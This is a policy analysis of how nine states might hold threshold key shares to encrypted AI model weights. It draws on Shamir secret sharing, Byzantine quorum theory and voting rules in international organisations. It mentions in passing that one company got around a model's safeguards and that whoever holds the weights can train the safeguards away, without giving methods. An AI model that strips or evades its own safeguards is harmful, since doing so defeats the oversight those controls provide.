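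Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called for a global standard guaranteeing "ownership of models, data, and local compute". ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports that Arthur Mensch, the co-founder of the French company Mistral, wrote that access had been restored but that Europeans had no part in the decision. Both men sell alternatives to American models, but they are right that a customer who owns the model and the computers it runs on can keep using it without anyone's permission.

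Other proposals would share benefits but keep control concentrated. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis used a G7 lunch to propose a US-led alliance that would set AI rules. The Chips for Peace framework, published by Lawfare, would let participating states share in AI-driven growth while cooperating on safety. It depends on the ability of the United States and its allies to deny chips and data centres to states that don't comply. That power would hold the agreement together, but it might also be used against a member that fell out with Washington.

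The argument for a bare majority of key-holders is therefore an inference from what these people want. If states share a key and must keep access to the weights even when they quarrel, then few of them should be needed to use the key.

### What a threshold of five buys

At m = 5, cutting off access takes five states, but any five can also release the weights over the objections of the other four.

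The table shows a quarrel in which the United States withholds its share and each of the other eight founders independently has a 30% chance of doing the same. The last column keeps the earlier assumption that each of the nine has a 10% chance of joining an improper release, whether or not there is a quarrel. All figures are illustrative.

| Threshold m (of 9) | Founders the US needs on its side to block | Chance that access fails in the quarrel | Chance of improper release |
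|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 44.8% | 0.0064% |
| 5 | 4 | 19.4% | 0.089% |
| 4 | 5 | 5.8% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.1% | 22.5% |

Lowering the threshold from six to five more than halves the chance of losing access. Whether that is worth the added risk of improper release depends on how likely the quarrel is. If the quarrel has a one in ten chance of happening over the life of the project, the lower threshold prevents about 2.5 blockages per hundred projects and causes about 0.08 improper releases. Lowering the threshold is then better as long as an improper release is less than about 31 times as bad as a blockage.

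Lowering the threshold again, from five to four, prevents about 1.4 blockages and causes about 0.74 releases, so it is worthwhile only if a release is less than about twice as bad as a blockage. Few people who worry about the spread of dangerous models would accept that ratio. On these numbers, availability is a much stronger argument for a bare majority than for any lower threshold.

A state that expects to be the target of the dispute may still want a lower threshold, because it needs m − 1 other states to help it decrypt the weights against the wishes of the strongest member. It must find five willing governments at six-of-nine and four at five-of-nine. Its access is independent of the others only at a threshold of one, which amounts to giving every state a copy.

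The strongest member will focus on the last column of the table. At m = 5, five of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, which supplies most of the equity in MacAskill's design. In June the US government barred every foreigner from a safeguarded model because one company had found a way around some of the safeguards. It seems very unlikely to let five foreign states decrypt the weights, since anyone who holds them can train the safeguards away. A low threshold makes the project more attractive to weaker members but less attractive to the United States, the member it most needs. A scheme could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for running the model than for releasing its weights.

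### The host can cut others off at any threshold

Even if all nine states agreed on a threshold of five, the key would secure access only for members that could also get the ciphertext (the encrypted file of weights) and enough computers to run the model.

If the only copy of the encrypted weights sat in American data centres, the other eight founders could still recover the 32-byte key at any threshold up to eight, but they would have no weights to decrypt. The United States would then have a veto that is not part of the key scheme. In June it cut off every foreign user by sending a letter to one American company, and it needed no key share to do so.

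Let h be the number of states that hold both a copy of the file and enough computers to run the model. The smallest group that can cut off access is then the smaller of two numbers:

min(n − m + 1, h)

If only one state hosts the model, that state can cut off access alone, whatever the threshold m. If three states host it, the smallest group that can cut off access has three members under both six-of-nine and five-of-nine, so lowering the threshold gains nothing. Lowering it from six to five helps only if at least five states can host the model. A government that wants secure access should therefore bargain for a copy of the weights and computers to run the model before it bargains over m.

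Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* likewise argues that Washington's control is strongest while an American company hosts the model, and weakest once the technology and expertise have spread. The article adds that software updates, monitoring and rules on permitted use can provide subtler control after the product is delivered. MacAskill's project would contract development out to American or American-owned companies, so even a founder with its own copy of the weights might depend on them for fixes.

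### Copies and computers in several countries

The obvious reply is to put a copy of the file in every member state, which would take little storage or bandwidth. At one byte per parameter, nine copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 25 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer each one in under 40 minutes. Because the file is encrypted, even a badly guarded building could hold a copy.

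Members need their copies before any dispute with the host government, which could refuse to let the file leave once relations had soured. Mayer Brown notes that a US rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights, although the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Members would also need a copy of every new model, or the host could leave them with outdated models by not sending the next one. The project could solve this by distributing copies as part of each training run, so that no model goes into service until every member has the file.

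Members would then have to check that the file is genuine. Well-encrypted weights look like random bytes, so a dishonest host could deposit meaningless data and nobody would know until a quorum tried to decrypt it. A supervised test decryption would show whether the file is genuine, but it would expose the weights for a while on somebody's machine.

Computers are harder to spread than files. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, any founder could afford the 14 needed to hold a model of that size, but serving a whole country's companies and agencies would take far more. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and expect a large gap to remain through 2030. They point to distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on the same training run, but add that developers have not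 yet demonstrated the newest methods at the largest scale.

Running a finished model is easier to divide because each country can run its own copy. In MacAskill's design, about half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States. If the other founders kept that half running during a dispute, they would lose capacity but keep access, leaving them much better off than European users of Mythos were in June.

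Spreading the computers across countries could weaken the threshold, though. A state that runs the model on its own chips may be able to copy the readable weights and then use them without the other keyholders' approval, as a developer that keeps the plaintext could. Preventing this would take the same unproven hardware protection that the project would need against the United States. Without that protection, putting data centres in five countries would create five places where a government could take a copy.

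## The case for taking the threshold from fault-tolerance theory

The arguments for high and low thresholds both depend on how likely states are to collude or withhold their key shares, and on how much worse one failure is than the other. Computer scientists instead choose thresholds for services run by several machines by assuming that up to f machines may misbehave at once, and working out which thresholds keep the service correct and available whatever those machines do. For nine states, this method points to a threshold of five if decryption is the only thing the states do together, and six if they must also agree on policies or on who holds the key shares.

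Unlike the earlier tables, this method doesn't assume that states decide independently. The f misbehaving states can be any of the nine, and they can plan together. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, design for an adversary who controls all the faulty machines and can delay messages from the honest ones, though not indefinitely.

### Byzantine faults

A machine that crashes gives no answer, which is fairly easy to plan for. A machine with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including giving different answers to different people. Engineers generally assumed that three machines could cope with one faulty one until Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, that a faulty machine can defeat any traditional three-machine method by sending inconsistent information to the other two. They found that tolerating f such faults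 takes 3f + 1 machines in general, but only 2f + 1 if the machines sign their messages digitally.

Suppose State 1 tells State 2 that it approves a decryption and tells State 3 that it refuses. When States 2 and 3 compare what they heard, neither can tell whether State 1 lied or the other is misreporting what State 1 said. If State 1 has to sign its messages, States 2 and 3 can compare them and see that it contradicted itself.

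The problem got its name later from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals around an enemy city who must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some are traitors. With oral messages, the loyal generals can agree only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

A key-holder with a Byzantine fault might pass its key share to an ally, send a false decryption share, sign two contradictory agreements, or say nothing.

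### Decryption needs 2f + 1 states

Suppose that up to f of the n key-holders are faulty, and that they might either collude or withhold. The earlier constraint on m then applies with f colluders and f withholders:

f + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − f

which is possible only if n ≥ 2f + 1.

With nine states, f can be at most four, and that maximum requires m to be five. If the designers fear only three faulty states, they can choose any threshold from four to six, and if they fear two, any from three to seven. A designer who cared only about decryption and wanted the largest possible f would choose a bare majority, as Shamir suggested.

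The calculation assumes that somebody can check the decryption shares, since a faulty state might send a false one. Cryptographic proofs can do this, but with nine states trial and error would also work. Standard file encryption reveals whether a key is correct, so the states could combine their decryption shares five at a time until one combination opened the file. There are only 126 combinations, and even with four false shares, one combination would contain only valid shares.

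### Why agreement needs overlapping groups

When two different groups of five decrypt the same file, they get the same weights, because any five points on Shamir's curve give the same key. The groups don't need a member in common, because their results can't conflict.

Other decisions can conflict, such as which policy governs use of the model and which office in each country holds the key share. Suppose five signatures are enough to change the list of key-holders, and a dispute splits the nine states. States 1 to 5 sign a list that removes State 9, and States 5 to 9 sign a rival list that removes State 1. Because State 5 signed both, each list has five genuine signatures, and a data centre that sees only one list has no reason to doubt it. Each side could then carry out a resharing, which replaces all the key shares with new ones for the same key. This would create two properly authorized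 sets of key-holders, each able to decrypt the weights without the state it had removed.

Engineers call a group large enough to act a quorum, and they prevent this kind of split by making quorums overlap. Two quorums of m states have 2m places between them. Only n states exist to fill those places, so at least 2m − n states must belong to both. If at most f states are faulty, the overlap is certain to include an honest state when

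2m − n ≥ f + 1

An honest state signs only one list for each version number, so two rival lists with the same number cannot both reach m signatures if any two quorums share an honest state. With a threshold of six, any two quorums share at least three states. If two of the nine are faulty, at least one of those three is honest.

The table shows how many faulty states each threshold withstands in a nine-state scheme. A double-signer is a state that signs contradictory decisions.

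| Threshold m (of 9) | States that any two quorums share | Double-signers withstood | Withholders withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

A faulty state might sign twice or withhold its signature, so the scheme tolerates f faulty states only if both of the last two columns are at least f. Thresholds of six and seven both tolerate two, more than any other threshold. Six tolerates one more withholder than seven but two fewer double-signers. At five, a single double-signer can cause a split, and below five a split can happen without any, because two groups of four need not share a member.

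The fault-tolerance argument is probably the best available reason for MacAskill's choice of two-thirds, though it supports his voting rule more directly than his rule for the key. Under the voting rule in Forethought's note, the founders could approve two contradictory sets of values for the AI only if at least three of them voted for both.

### Out-of-date lists

Overlap also helps when a state suppresses news. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, studied data that many servers store and that clients read and update through quorums. One of their examples is a directory of public keys. Because an authority signs each entry, a faulty server cannot forge one, but it can ignore an update and keep handing out the old entry. It might then hide that the authority has cancelled a stolen key.

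Suppose a spy steals one state's key share, and six states sign a new list cancelling it. A data centre then asks six states for the current list. Two faulty states send the old list, which still carries valid signatures, and others have not yet received the new one. The six states that signed the new list and the six that answer have at least three members in common, and at least one of these is honest. The data centre therefore receives the new list and can recognise it by its higher version number.

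Malkhi and Reiter's formula for the size of a quorum with signed data is (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, which gives six when n is nine and f is two. If states reported the list without signatures, a data centre could believe a report only if at least three states gave it, since two might be lying. Any two quorums would then have to share at least five states, which raises the threshold from six to seven.

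Cachin (2004), in *Distributing Trust on the Internet*, reviewed three of the leading systems of this kind at the time and found that none could change its members securely by itself. Usually a trusted "dealer" had to make the change, and in his own system the dealer also chose and distributed the keys. He listed automatic, secure changes of membership as an open challenge, and noted that methods for refreshing shared keys could also redistribute a key to a new group. Nine governments that distrust one another would need such a method, because they are unlikely to agree on a dealer.

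### When silence and delay look alike

Nine states can tolerate three faulty members when they only decrypt, but not when they have to reach agreement. Faulty states may not respond, so the others must be able to act without them. A quorum can therefore have at most n − f members, where n is the number of states and f is the number of faulty states to be tolerated. But a state that hasn't responded may be honest and slow, because its cabinet is still debating or someone has cut its communications. If the silent states are all honest, all f faulty states could be among those that responded.

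Two quorums of n − f members share at least n − 2f states, and to be sure that one of them is honest the designers need

n − 2f ≥ f + 1

which means n ≥ 3f + 1. Withstanding two faulty states takes at least seven members, and withstanding three takes ten. The ten-member scheme would need a threshold of seven.

*Communication-Efficient BFT Protocols Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption*, by Yandamuri, Abraham and colleagues, describes two ways around this limit. Both let a scheme tolerate faults in fewer than half of its members, or up to four of nine.

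One way is to set a firm time limit on messages. Each state forwards every signature it receives to all the others, and nobody acts on a new list until the limit has passed. If State 5 has signed two rival lists, every honest state sees both signatures before either list takes effect. Five-of-nine would then be safe for agreement as well as for decryption. However, the time limit has to hold every time. If a cyberattack or a war delays messages for longer than the designers allowed, two contradictory lists could take effect. Such delays are most likely in the kind of crisis that the scheme is meant to survive. A long limit, perhaps of several weeks, would reduce this risk but slow down every change.

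The other way is to give each state a small device that keeps a log, signs each entry, and never signs two different entries for the same place in the log. State 5's device would not sign the second list. Yandamuri and colleagues name YubiKeys (small security keys) and TPMs (security chips found in many computers) as devices that can do this. They add that the device is simple enough for many manufacturers to make, which would help governments that distrust one another's suppliers. But each government would have its own device in its own laboratory and could spend as much time and money as it liked taking the device apart, so the guarantee might be good enough for companies but not for intelligence agencies.

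### Listing the coalitions to fear

Counting faulty states treats all groups of the same size alike. New Zealand and Germany count for as much as the United States and Britain, although few people would worry equally about both pairs. Malkhi and Reiter similarly note that an attacker who captures one server may find it easier to capture others in the same building or running the same software.

Designers can instead list the groups whose corruption a system should tolerate. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance on General Hybrid Adversary Structures* defines an adversary structure as, in effect, a list of all such groups. The list might include the group of all Linux machines and the group of all Windows machines, but not the two groups combined.

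Hirt and Maurer worked out when such a list is manageable, in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*. Their two conditions are as follows:

- Q2: no two coalitions on the list include every participant between them.
- Q3: no three coalitions on the list include every participant between them.

If the list contains every group of f participants, Q2 is equivalent to n ≥ 2f + 1 and Q3 to n ≥ 3f + 1, so these conditions generalize the two bounds above. Decryption requires Q2. Suppose two coalitions on the list, A and B, together include everyone. If A withholds, the states outside A must be able to decrypt, and all of them belong to B. So B can decrypt on its own, which the designers wanted to prevent. Malkhi and Reiter show that quorums with signed data can work if and only if Q3 holds.

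*General Secure Multi-party Computation from any Linear Secret-Sharing Scheme* (Cramer, Damgård and Maurer, 2000) gives an example with six players. A scheme that only counts cheaters can withstand one, because withstanding two requires seven players. Yet the six players could withstand cheating by any one of the groups {1}, {2, 4}, {2, 5, 6}, {3, 5}, {3, 6} and {4, 5, 6}, some of which have three members. This list satisfies Q3 because no three of its groups together include all six players. Player 1 appears only in {1}, and player 3 only in {3, 5} and {3, 6}, so the third group would have to contain players 2 and 4 together with 5 or 6, and the list has no such group.

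### Three blocs among nine founders

Suppose the designers of the nine-state project fear three blocs, or groups of key-holders that tend to make the same decisions: the Five Eyes countries, Germany with the Netherlands, and Japan with South Korea. These blocs are only illustrative, and it would take evidence to show whether their members would act together.

The two largest blocs together have seven of the nine members, so the list satisfies Q2, and some rule exists under which no bloc can force or block a decryption. That rule can't be an ordinary threshold, because m would have to be at least six to stop the Five Eyes from decrypting alone, and at most four to let the other four states decrypt when the Five Eyes refuse.

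The designers could instead use Shamir's scheme twice. They would first split the key into three pieces, any two of which recover it, and assign one piece to each bloc. They would then split each piece among the members of its bloc, so that any three of the Five Eyes countries, or both countries in a pair, could recover their bloc's piece. The Five Eyes would have only one piece, which is not enough to decrypt, and the two pairs could decrypt without them.

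This rule protects only against the coalitions on the list. If Germany and Japan both withheld, two of the three pieces would be unusable and nobody could decrypt the weights, whereas under six-of-nine four states would have to withhold to block decryption. The designers could let either member of a pair use the pair's piece alone, but then Germany and Japan could decrypt the weights by themselves. The United States would probably object to either version, because Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could release the weights without it.

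The list also fails Q3, because the three blocs together include all nine states. The states could decrypt safely, but without firm time limits or special devices they could not safely agree on a new list of key-holders. If the designers decided that Japan and South Korea would not act together and listed them separately, the three largest groups would include only eight states and the list would satisfy Q3. Malkhi and Reiter reach the same result for clusters of servers, where at least four clusters are needed if any one might be faulty at a time.

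Cramer and colleagues also consider two groups that distrust each other, as two rival alliances might in a larger project, but whose own members are on friendly terms. With 20 members in each group, they assume up to 18 cheaters if all come from one group, or up to three if they come from both. These possible sets of cheaters satisfy Q3, yet a scheme that counts all members equally withstands no more than 13 cheaters out of 40. Cramer and colleagues report that no weighted threshold, which gives some members more weight than others, works for this case either.

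### Who decides what f is

The obvious objection is that choosing f is a political judgement. The mathematics cannot show whether two, three or four of the nine founders might go wrong together, and listing the feared coalitions takes even more political judgement than choosing a single number. Engineers can make their value of f more plausible by running different software on each machine and putting the machines in different places, but the project cannot redesign its member governments in the same way.

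The theory allows a range of thresholds, and the choice among them still depends on how much worse a release would be than a blockage. Choosing the largest possible f leaves only m = 5, but it doesn't avoid this question. It gives equal protection against collusion and withholding, which people who think a release is far worse have no reason to accept.

The theory's definition of a fault is also a problem for weight custody. Malkhi and Reiter call a server correct if it obeys its specification. Database operators roughly agree on what that specification is, but governments that share model weights may not. A state that refuses to decrypt because it thinks the model is dangerous could be doing what supporters of a high threshold want key-holders to do. Under the theory, that refusal is a fault, and the threshold should be set so that it has no effect. So the upper limit on m makes sense only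 for accidents, outages and refusals that the designers have already decided are wrongful.

These objections are strong enough that nobody should pick six merely because (9 + 2 + 1)/2 is six. But the bounds can still rule out designs that cannot work. No threshold for nine members can both withstand four faulty ones and prevent contradictory decisions, unless the members can rely on time limits or special devices. Without those, doing both would take 13 members, and a negotiator can check this without estimating how likely the four are to misbehave.

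## The case for weighted shares and vetoes, as in international organizations

Under the simplest form of fault-tolerance theory, New Zealand's key share counts the same as that of the United States, as it does under MacAskill's rule for the key. In his design the United States would own 52% of the project but hold one of the nine key shares. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights against its wishes, though together they would own only about 11% of the project.

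The founders of many international organisations have given powerful members extra votes or a veto, partly because those members contribute more and partly because they might otherwise stay out. MacAskill partly agrees. In a footnote to the Forethought newsletter edition, he says his group of founders may be the best feasible option if the project needs the United States and the United States would not accept less influence.

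Weighted shares and vetoes can also be defended as fair. Carlos Romulo, a Philippine delegate to the 1945 conference that founded the United Nations, defended the great powers' veto by saying that equal votes gave each citizen of Iceland as much voting power as 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Payton (2010) replies in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* that, on this reasoning, India, Indonesia and Brazil should have received more votes than Britain or France. The American claim to extra weight in a custody project would rest on money, chips and AI companies, and only slightly on population.

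### Whether powerful states refuse equal votes

History gives this view some support. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the International Trade Organization, planned in the 1940s, never started because its votes did not favour the Western powers. The overview also says that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, because it wanted weighted votes. But the overview is a self-described rough note by a non-expert, and its explanation of the seabed case is incomplete. The United States signed revised terms in 1994, but the Senate never approved them, and opponents there objected to much more than the voting rules.

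The United States has also joined organisations in which every member has one vote. It accepted this in the postwar trade agreement GATT because, according to Forethought's overview, GATT was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. Powerful states also accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly, after making sure that its resolutions would not bind them.

Powerful states seem willing to accept equal votes when being outvoted would do them little harm. But the United States could lose its lead in AI if six other states decrypted the weights and one of them leaked a copy, so it would probably want more than one share in nine.

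Some proposals give the strongest states nearly all the control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, which would put an Executive Council in charge of amendments and independent verification. The institute expects the council to consist at first, and perhaps permanently, of the United States and China, because they lead the world in AI.

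### Who can block a decision under existing rules

Each voting rule creates its own blocking coalitions, and some of them are very small.

| Rule | What it takes to act | Smallest groups that can block |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund, major decisions | 85% of the votes | The United States alone |
| UN Security Council, substantive decisions | 9 of 15 members, with no permanent member voting against | Any one of the 5 permanent members, or any 7 members |
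| Council of the EU, on a Commission proposal | 15 of 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population | 4 states with more than 35% of the population, or any 13 states |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, entry into force | Ratification by all 44 states listed in Annex 2 | Any one of the 44 |
| Six-of-nine example | 6 of 9 founders | Any 4 founders |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, allocates votes mainly by quota, the money each member subscribes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes, depending on the issue. The United States holds 17.43% of the quotas but about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF's table, because every member also gets the same number of basic votes. It is the only country that can block a decision that needs 85% on its own. Lowering the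 requirement to 80% would end this veto, but that change would need 85% of the votes. The United States has a similar veto over amendments at the World Bank, where it has 16.05% of the votes in the main lending arm, according to the bank's *United States* page for April 2026.

The permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) insisted on a veto. The smaller countries insisted on a high supermajority, so that the great powers would also need the votes of several elected members. The voting rule includes both conditions, and each protects a different group.

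Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the EU's population, enough to block any proposal if only population counted. EU governments therefore added a rule that a blocking minority based on population must include at least four states.

The negotiators of the nuclear test-ban treaty made sure that no state with nuclear technology could stay outside while the others bound themselves. The treaty can enter into force only if all 44 states listed in Annex 2 ratify it. These states took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it has never entered into force. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. Giving a veto to every state that matters can create so many vetoes that some state is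 almost certain to use one.

### Two cost curves

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. They drew two curves:

- External cost is what a member expects to lose from decisions that others make over their objections. It falls as the required number rises, and it reaches zero at unanimity, when nobody can act without that member.
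- Decision cost is the time and effort it takes to get enough members to agree. It rises with the required number, and it rises steeply near unanimity, because each member then knows that the others need their consent.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why that rule should generally be a bare majority.

The first table of thresholds for nine states contains a rough version of both curves, with improper release as the external cost and blockage as the decision cost. If a release is 100 times as bad as a blockage, the expected cost is about 9% of the harm of one blockage at a threshold of five, falls to 1.5% at six, and rises to 5.3% at seven. The real decision costs would be higher at every threshold, because governments might spend weeks negotiating even the decryptions that eventually went ahead.

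Buchanan and Tullock imagined people choosing a rule without knowing which side of future disputes they would be on, but founding governments know a good deal about this. If the United States thinks a release is 10,000 times as bad as a blockage, and its allies think it is 100 times as bad, the same calculation gives a threshold of seven for the United States and six for its allies. They could compromise on seven, but New Zealand would then also gain blocking power it had not asked for.

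A veto for the United States addresses its worry more directly. On the earlier assumption that each state has a 10% chance of joining an improper release, the chance that six of the other eight founders decrypt without the United States is 0.0023%, and a veto reduces it to zero. But the veto makes the other founders more likely to be blocked. If each state also has a 10% chance of withholding, the chance of a blockage rises from 0.83% to 10.5%, nearly all of it because the United States might withhold. With five vetoes, as in the Security Council, the chance would be at least 41%.

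Posner and Sykes applied similar reasoning to international organisations in 2014. According to Forethought's overview, they argue that a stricter voting rule raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers "exploitation costs", because fewer states can be outvoted. They expect weaker rules in organisations whose members are alike, and in organisations of rich states, which tend to value the future more. The nine founders are all rich democracies, which suggests a fairly low threshold. But they differ greatly in how much they would lose from a wrongful release or a blockage, which favours a stricter rule.

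### What founders have actually chosen

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. According to Forethought's overview, about 45% decide by majority with one vote per state, 35% require unanimity and 20% weight their votes. Small organisations and security organisations are more likely to require unanimity. Development banks and organisations that manage trade in a commodity typically weight their votes. Whether the founders were democracies made no significant difference.

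A custody project would be small and concerned with security, like the organisations that give every member a veto, but it would also depend on very unequal contributions, like the development banks. The data therefore give no clear prediction. They also record only which rules founders chose, so a common rule may still have worked badly.

The overview lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting. This matters more for keys than for most decisions, because a small state outvoted on decryption can withhold its decryption share. If four small founders did so in the six-of-nine example, the decryption could not go ahead despite the vote.

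### An exit clause in place of a veto

Weak states that cannot get a veto often get the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, looked for exit clauses in the founding treaties of 264 organisations created since the Second World War. Exit clauses appear in 41% of the organisations that decide unanimously (39 of 94), 57% of those that decide by majority with equal votes (70 of 122), and 77% of those that weight their votes (37 of 48). In their regressions, the predicted probability of an exit clause was 26 percentage points higher under majority voting than under unanimity, and 34 points higher under weighted voting than under unanimity. They do not claim that the voting rule causes the exit clause, since founders choose both at once.

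They explain the pattern with a bargaining model. Suppose that an organisation is worth 20 to its strong members and 10 to its weak ones, and that the strong members can later pass policies that transfer value from the weak members to themselves:

- With a veto, the weak members block every such policy and keep their 10.
- With a free right to leave, they put up with losing up to 10 before they go. The strong members take all of it and end with 30.
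- With neither, and if leaving without a legal right costs the weak members 5, the strong members can take 15. The weak members end up 5 worse off than if they had never joined, so they refuse to join in the first place.

The strong members therefore have to offer one of the two protections, and they prefer to offer the right to leave. In practice the strong rarely take everything, and even a threat to leave can restrain them. Daßler and colleagues' *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* quotes a US State Department adviser who wrote, about the founding of the IMF, that the small nations' right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger ones.

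An exit clause would protect the founders of a custody project less after training than before it, because a threat to leave works only if the other members would lose something. Before training, a founder can withhold its money or chips. After training, the others have already spent the money and still hold the encrypted weights, and they can issue new key shares that exclude the state that left. The Netherlands would keep some bargaining power, because the project would need new chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. New Zealand would have almost none, so it would need a veto more than the Netherlands but be less likely to get one.

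### Giving a state more than one key share

Designers can increase one state's weight by giving it several key shares. Suppose the United States holds between one and four shares while each of the other eight founders holds one. The designers raise the threshold by one for each extra American share, so the United States always needs five partners to decrypt. The last two columns use the same 10% chances as before.

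| US key shares | Shares needed | Other founders needed to decrypt without the US | Founders the US needs on its side to block | Chance of improper release | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.0044% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | 8 | 1 | 0.0043% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 9 of 12 | Not possible | 0 | 0.0043% | 10.5% |

Four shares would give the United States a veto. With three, the other eight founders could overrule it, but only if they all agreed. Two shares may be the best compromise, because seven of the eight allies would have to act together to decrypt without the United States, and the chance of a blockage remains fairly low. In every row, the extra shares add very little security against release, because the figures assume that states decide independently. The extra shares are useful mainly for persuading the United States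 to join.

A state's share of the keys is a poor guide to its influence. Researchers measure a member's influence by counting the groups that can act with that member but not without it. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, cites Leech's finding that the United States' power is much greater than its share of the votes. It also reports that this power falls steeply as the required majority rises.

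In the 12-share scheme with a threshold of seven, the United States is pivotal in 210 groups and each other founder in 28, so the United States has about 48% of the influence with a third of the shares. With a threshold of nine, it is pivotal in 93 groups and each other founder in 35, and its influence falls to 25%. The higher threshold gives the United States a veto, but the country then needs more allies to agree before it can decrypt.

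### Building a veto by splitting the key twice

The dealer can give one state a veto without issuing extra shares by splitting the key into two pieces that add up to it, giving one piece to that state, and dividing the other among the rest. With the earlier key of 5, mod 11, suppose the dealer picks 9 at random for the United States. That leaves 7, since 9 + 7 = 16, or 5 mod 11. The dealer then shares the 7 among three allies with the line 7 + 2x, so that they receive 9, 0 and 2. Any two allies can recover the 7, but they need the American 9 to get the key, and the United States can learn nothing about the key from the 9 alone. With nine founders, the dealer would share the second piece among the other eight so that any five could recover it, and the result would match the last row of the table.

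The same method can enforce two conditions at once, as in the EU's rule on states and population. The dealer shares one piece equally among the member states and the other in proportion to their populations, so a group needs enough states to recover the first and enough total population to recover the second. The EU also requires at least four states to form a blocking minority. Enforcing that rule would take a further layer, because it allows some groups to act even though they fall short on population.

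These schemes add very little overhead for nine governments, since four 32-byte shares take up only 128 bytes. The overhead matters when thousands of participants have very unequal weights, as in blockchains where a participant's influence depends on how much money it has deposited.

### Shares that grow with a state's weight

*Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) addresses that larger problem. Its scheme builds on a method by Garg and colleagues, in which each participant receives one remainder whose length depends on the participant's weight. Suppose the key is 3, chosen from 0 to 4, and the dealer hides it by adding a random multiple of 5, say 300. The result is 303, but the states know only that it is below 605. The dealer divides 303 by 97 and gives the remainder, 12, to State A, which has the most weight. State B gets the remainder after division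 by 11, which is 6, and State C gets the remainder after division by 7, which is 2.

A and C can recover the key because 303 is the only number below 605 that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 97 and 2 when divided by 7. Dividing 303 by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the key. A and B can recover it the same way. B and C together can only narrow the number down to seven candidates (72, 149, 226, 303, 380, 457 and 534), whose remainders when divided by 5 include every possible key. A alone also has seven candidates. So A has a veto but cannot act alone, and it holds one longer number instead of several shares. The seven candidates are not spread evenly over the five keys, so B and C learn a little about the key. Real schemes add far larger random numbers to make this leak negligible.

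The drawback is a gap between two thresholds. Groups above the upper one can recover the key and groups below the lower one learn essentially nothing, but neither is guaranteed for groups in between. At a common security level, the gap must be more than 256 bits wide. A scheme that lets six equal states recover the key but not five would therefore need shares at least as long as Shamir's, so the nine founders would gain nothing by switching.

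Shehata and colleagues add a way to prove that the dealer has handed out consistent shares, which matters when the members distrust the dealer. For a case based on the Ethereum blockchain, the proof is less than 2 kilobytes, and the scheme uses up to 20 times less bandwidth than unweighted ones. Computing the proof is still slow.

Shehata and colleagues' scheme also limits how unequal the members can be. With standard parameters, the largest weight can be at most about 118 times the smallest, so if the United States had a weight of 52, a state with a weight below about 0.44 could not hold its own share. They suggest that very small participants could pool their weights, or that the scheme could split a very large weight into several parts.

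### Votes and keys in the six-of-nine proposal

If key shares in MacAskill's scheme were proportional to equity, the United States would hold about 78% of the founders' shares, because it would own 52 of their 67 points of equity. If decryption required two-thirds of the founders' shares, the United States could decrypt the weights alone, which the encryption is meant to prevent. Forethought's overview describes how Intelsat's members handled a similar imbalance. At first, if they could not agree unanimously on an important matter, the United States needed other members to supply a further 12.5% of the votes. For some decisions, this requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. The permanent rules, from 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes however much it used the satellites.

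MacAskill avoids the problem by counting founders equally for the key, but the key rule then conflicts with the voting rule. The main text of the Forethought note requires two-thirds of the votes to release the weights, so the United States, with 52%, can veto a release. Yet six of the other eight founders can decrypt the weights without the United States.

The United States and five allies could also decrypt the weights after losing a vote. If all the equity carries votes and the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, those six countries have about 61% of the votes, short of the required two-thirds. All nine founders together have 67%, only a third of a point more than required. In practice, most major decisions would depend on countries outside the founding group, and those countries would hold no part of the key.

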